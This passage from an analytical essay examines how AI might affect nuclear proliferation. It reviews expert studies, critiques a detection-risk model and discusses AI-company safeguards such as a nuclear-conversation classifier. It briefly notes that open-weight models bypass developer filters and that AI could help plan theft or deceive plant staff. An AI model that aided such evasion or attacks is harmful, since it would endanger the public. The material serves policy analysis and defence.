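Most specialists expect AI to help those who already have skills and plants. Bajema and Zarka (2025) reached this conclusion in *Revolution or Evolution?* after a year-long study of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, held a workshop and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. Each of the main nuclear questions drew 20 to 42 answers, mostly from people in the United States and allied countries. The study looked five to ten years ahead and avoided speculative scenarios.

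Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear results as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", and the survey's respondents broadly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Bajema and Zarka think AI could help optimise enrichment, find savings in manufacturing and support some design work. But it cannot itself produce weapon-usable uranium or plutonium or replace practical experience, and they conclude it does not much reduce the overall cost and risk of a weapons programme.

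One of their arguments is that a government would first ask whether it needs AI at all, since older methods already work. This is persuasive about AI as a source of new scientific ideas, because a weapons programme can use a 1960s centrifuge design. It is less persuasive about execution, because a state using old, well-understood methods mainly needs people who can carry them out competently, and an AI engineer might supply some of that competence.

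Bajema and Zarka also argue that AI is only as good as its data, and that much of the relevant data is secret or unavailable. The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against this argument for weapon design, because its physicists had no secret data either. The argument is stronger for production, because much of what a plant's staff know was never written down and so is not in any text that a company could use to train an AI model.

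Bajema and Zarka allow for exceptions in their study. They write that AI could take on more hands-on work if engineers combine it with robots, including humanoid ones. AI that mastered the basic laws of physics and chemistry could help with many more stages of a programme. AI that matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field might advance science by itself, which would reduce the need for tacit knowledge. In the appendix, they add that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could reduce the time and space a nuclear programme needs.

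The verdict therefore holds only for AI that cannot yet do these things. It is also a summary of opinions. The published appendix describes the nuclear answers with phrases such as "most respondents" and gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how large the dissenting minority was. Bajema and Zarka deliberately chose respondents who advise governments. These people know weapons programmes well but may not be good at predicting AI.

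### Why new technology may change little

Montgomery reaches a similar conclusion from history. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, and a state can get stuck at any of them.

- Diffusion: new users get access to the technology, which other governments can limit with export controls, monitoring or sabotage.
- Adoption: they put it to regular use, for which they need tacit knowledge, money and a suitable industry.
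- Integration: they change their existing organisation to fit it, which poor management or weak motivation can prevent.
- Stabilisation: once the technology has spread, other governments limit its effects, for example by strengthening norms or agreeing on arms control.

Montgomery uses the Khan network, which sold centrifuge designs and parts, as his test case. He argues that if these did so little for some of the buyers, general-purpose technologies such as AI should do even less. He expects their net effect to be small, partly because each new route to a weapon has provoked stronger controls.

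Experience with centrifuge parts is an imperfect guide to how AI would affect weapons programmes. Khan's customers lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, and an AI system that could explain and correct a design might fill some of that gap. AI is also much easier to adopt than a centrifuge, because people already use it for ordinary work. Montgomery's last two stages are more likely to apply to AI, because it does not make a government better organised, and other governments would react if they saw it helping weapons programmes.

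Terrorist groups cannot realistically produce fissile material, so their main obstacle is getting access to it. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that also published Bajema and Zarka's study, calls this access the main bottleneck because such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, reports that experts at workshops held with VCDNP named the theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that releases radiation as the most serious outcomes.

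For AI developers, the workshops' main question was whether AI could help someone steal material or sabotage a site. The experts thought it might, by collecting scattered public information, helping to plan an attack or producing convincing messages to deceive staff. The forum says AI could accelerate existing threats and suggests that strengthening the sites may do more good than restricting AI models.

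The forum limited the workshops to the security of civilian sites, partly because outsiders cannot assess weapons development without secret information. The workshops therefore did not compare stealing fissile material with producing it. They provide good evidence about what a terrorist group would need, but little about a government with its own ore and engineers.

Other experts are less confident about production. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research and campaign group. The report calls material the most significant technological barrier to a weapon, but several interviewees feared that combining AI with advanced manufacturing could make secret enrichment easier, by giving more people access to known methods or by finding new ones.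 They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a whole weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues present these as individual views, not a consensus.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025) make a more detailed case for concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, arguing that the technologies that help a state hide a programme are now improving faster than those that help others find it. Companies make AI better at science and engineering because customers pay for it, whatever the effect on proliferation. Detection tools have few buyers, and governments have tended to improve them in bursts after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991.

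They reply to Montgomery that AI is a general-purpose product, so states are likely to already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison is weak, because racing a drone is a lot like flying a military one, but no hobby resembles uranium enrichment.

#### How the calculation works

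Allison and Herzog give each side a score. P is a state's ability to avoid detection, and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 in 2025 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which favours the detectors. P then follows an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. P grows almost exponentially at first and levels off at 120. D stays flat apart from two upgrades, of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

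Pr = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This chance is close to 100% when the detectors are far ahead, 55% when the scores are equal, and never less than 10%. The last step is to add up the undetected attempts over ten years:

R = ∫ λ(1 − Pr) dt

λ is the number of attempts per year, which Allison and Herzog set at 0.05, or one every twenty years. They also calculate a version with "opportunism", in which states try more often when they think they will get away with it. In that version, λ rises towards four times its normal value once the hiding side is well ahead:

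λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1(RAI − 40)))]

P's initial doubling time is 36 months in the "Limited AI" scenario, 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and 7 months in "Transformative AI". In "Limited AI", AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. The table gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| Scenario | Basic case | With better detection | With opportunism | With both |
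|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

A value of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt, and 1.44 means a 76% chance.

"Better detection" means three larger upgrades, of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and sensors that respond more sharply to each point of advantage. In the Disruptive scenario, the hiding side then takes the lead after about 7.2 years instead of 4.4. In the Transformative scenario, better detection delays that lead by only about four months, from month 13 to month 17, so it hardly reduces the risk.

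Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should improve detection early. They think that if AI advances very quickly, governments would gain more by controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

#### A sign error

Equation 2, a simpler version of the detection formula, is printed with the wrong sign, so the chance of detection rises as the hiding side pulls ahead. It should fall, as it does in Equation 5, the version given above. The article's first appendix repeats the error, while the second uses the correct sign.

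The mistake seems to be only in the text, because Equation 5 gives approximately 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three basic cases, close to the published results. Equation 2 would give about 0.32, 0.22 and 0.05, which would make the fastest AI progress look safest.

Because of a second slip, Allison and Herzog's advice greatly overstates the benefit of a small increase in the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the Transformative cases. But in Equation 5 the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, so it would fall by only about 6%.

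#### What the numbers assume

Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they chose these parameters rather than measuring them, and they call the index a way to organise thinking, not to predict. The rate of 0.05 attempts a year comes from assuming that ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret programme. With that rate, the basic cases could never exceed 0.45, however good AI became. The figure of 1.44 depends on the further assumption that states would try up to four times as often.

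The starting point also favours the detectors too much. At an index of −30, the formula makes detection virtually certain, but Iran kept its enrichment programme secret for more than 15 years without modern AI. The seven-month figure is how long some AI capabilities have taken to double, but nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at the same rate.

The cap of 120 on P matters most for the material barrier because it represents limits on material and production that even superintelligent design tools could not remove. But 120 is about twice the detectors' highest score in the basic cases, so the cap still leaves the hiding side far ahead. If the cap were 40, the same formulas would give fewer than 0.01 undetected attempts in ten years at any speed of AI progress, but Allison and Herzog tested only caps between 100 and 140.

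The calculation therefore cannot show whether AI would overcome the material barrier, because the answer depends on where the cap is. It does support the conclusion that if hiding production becomes easy very quickly, detection upgrades that arrive every few years will come too late.

### The position in late 2026

AI has improved quickly since these studies appeared. By December 2026 it had solved famous open problems in mathematics, was doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research, and could do the parts of an engineer's job that take place on a computer. This progress is much closer to Allison and Herzog's fastest scenario than to their slowest, and it brings AI nearer to one of Bajema and Zarka's exceptions.

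AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the result, as with mathematical proofs and software. But engineers learn whether a production plant works by building and running it, which takes months or years and uses up equipment. AI that is skilled at research may shorten that process but cannot replace it.

Robots are further behind. They can reliably pick and pack parts on a factory line, but that is much easier than building and repairing an unfamiliar plant. General-purpose AI can control a simulated humanoid robot, but it still often fails at simple tasks. No factory yet makes complex industrial equipment from raw materials without human workers, so the cheapest cases in the Manhattan Project example remain hypothetical.

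Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do virtually all human work before 2030, and others expect this around 2040. Even if the earlier forecast is right, enrichment plants would not become cheap immediately, because someone would first have to build the robots and factories. But a barrier that depends on skilled labour could weaken within the working life of a reactor ordered today.

### AI as a help to detection

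Inspectors and intelligence agencies can also use AI. Allison and Herzog describe how the IAEA is applying machine learning to remote monitoring, while intelligence agencies search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. The National Academies' webinar announcement *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* suggests using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a plant, to find weaknesses in safeguards before construction.

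Results so far are mixed. Montgomery cites an American project that used machine learning to search news articles for signs of proliferation, but it missed known cases. He adds that users may not trust a system if they cannot see how it reached its findings. The IAEA's board, for example, is unlikely to act against a country based on an unexplained computer score.

Using AI to analyze air samples would also do little to help detect secret plants. A centrifuge plant releases very little material, and krypton-85 from civilian reprocessing would still hide the emissions of a small secret reprocessing plant. AI is more promising for sorting satellite images and purchase records, where the difficulty is the volume of data. Purchase records would become less useful, however, if automated industry reduced foreign purchases.

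### Safeguards at AI companies

AI companies have tried to stop their models from advising would-be bomb makers. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier, a program that labels conversations, that the company built for its AI model Claude. It did so with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff tested Claude for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that secrecy rules allowed them to share. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

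In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged no harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. Almost no prompts in real use are dangerous, so even a tiny false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and that a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

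Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". As the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* summarises the criticism, a model that has never seen nuclear secrets has none to reveal, so the classifier is pointless. This goes too far, because a model could still combine public information usefully, as Livermore's physicists did. A better objection is that the classifier protects knowledge, which is more widely available than fissile material.

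Filters of this kind also work only on AI that a company runs itself. A government could train its own model or download an open-weight one, which anyone can run without the developer's filters. Allison and Herzog therefore want export-control agreements to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work. Such controls would be hard to enforce because people can copy model files.

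Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that AI companies and the US government concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and may miss simpler and more likely ways for terrorists to use AI. It may be right that these uses are more likely, but a nuclear attack could kill so many people that even a small chance of one deserves attention.

Governments have done less than the companies on AI and proliferation. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 experts from governments, research institutes and AI companies discussed nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers later adopted seven principles, one of which is that AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation. A month after the meeting, negotiators at the Non-Proliferation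 Treaty's review conference removed specific wording on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft, which the conference then failed to adopt.
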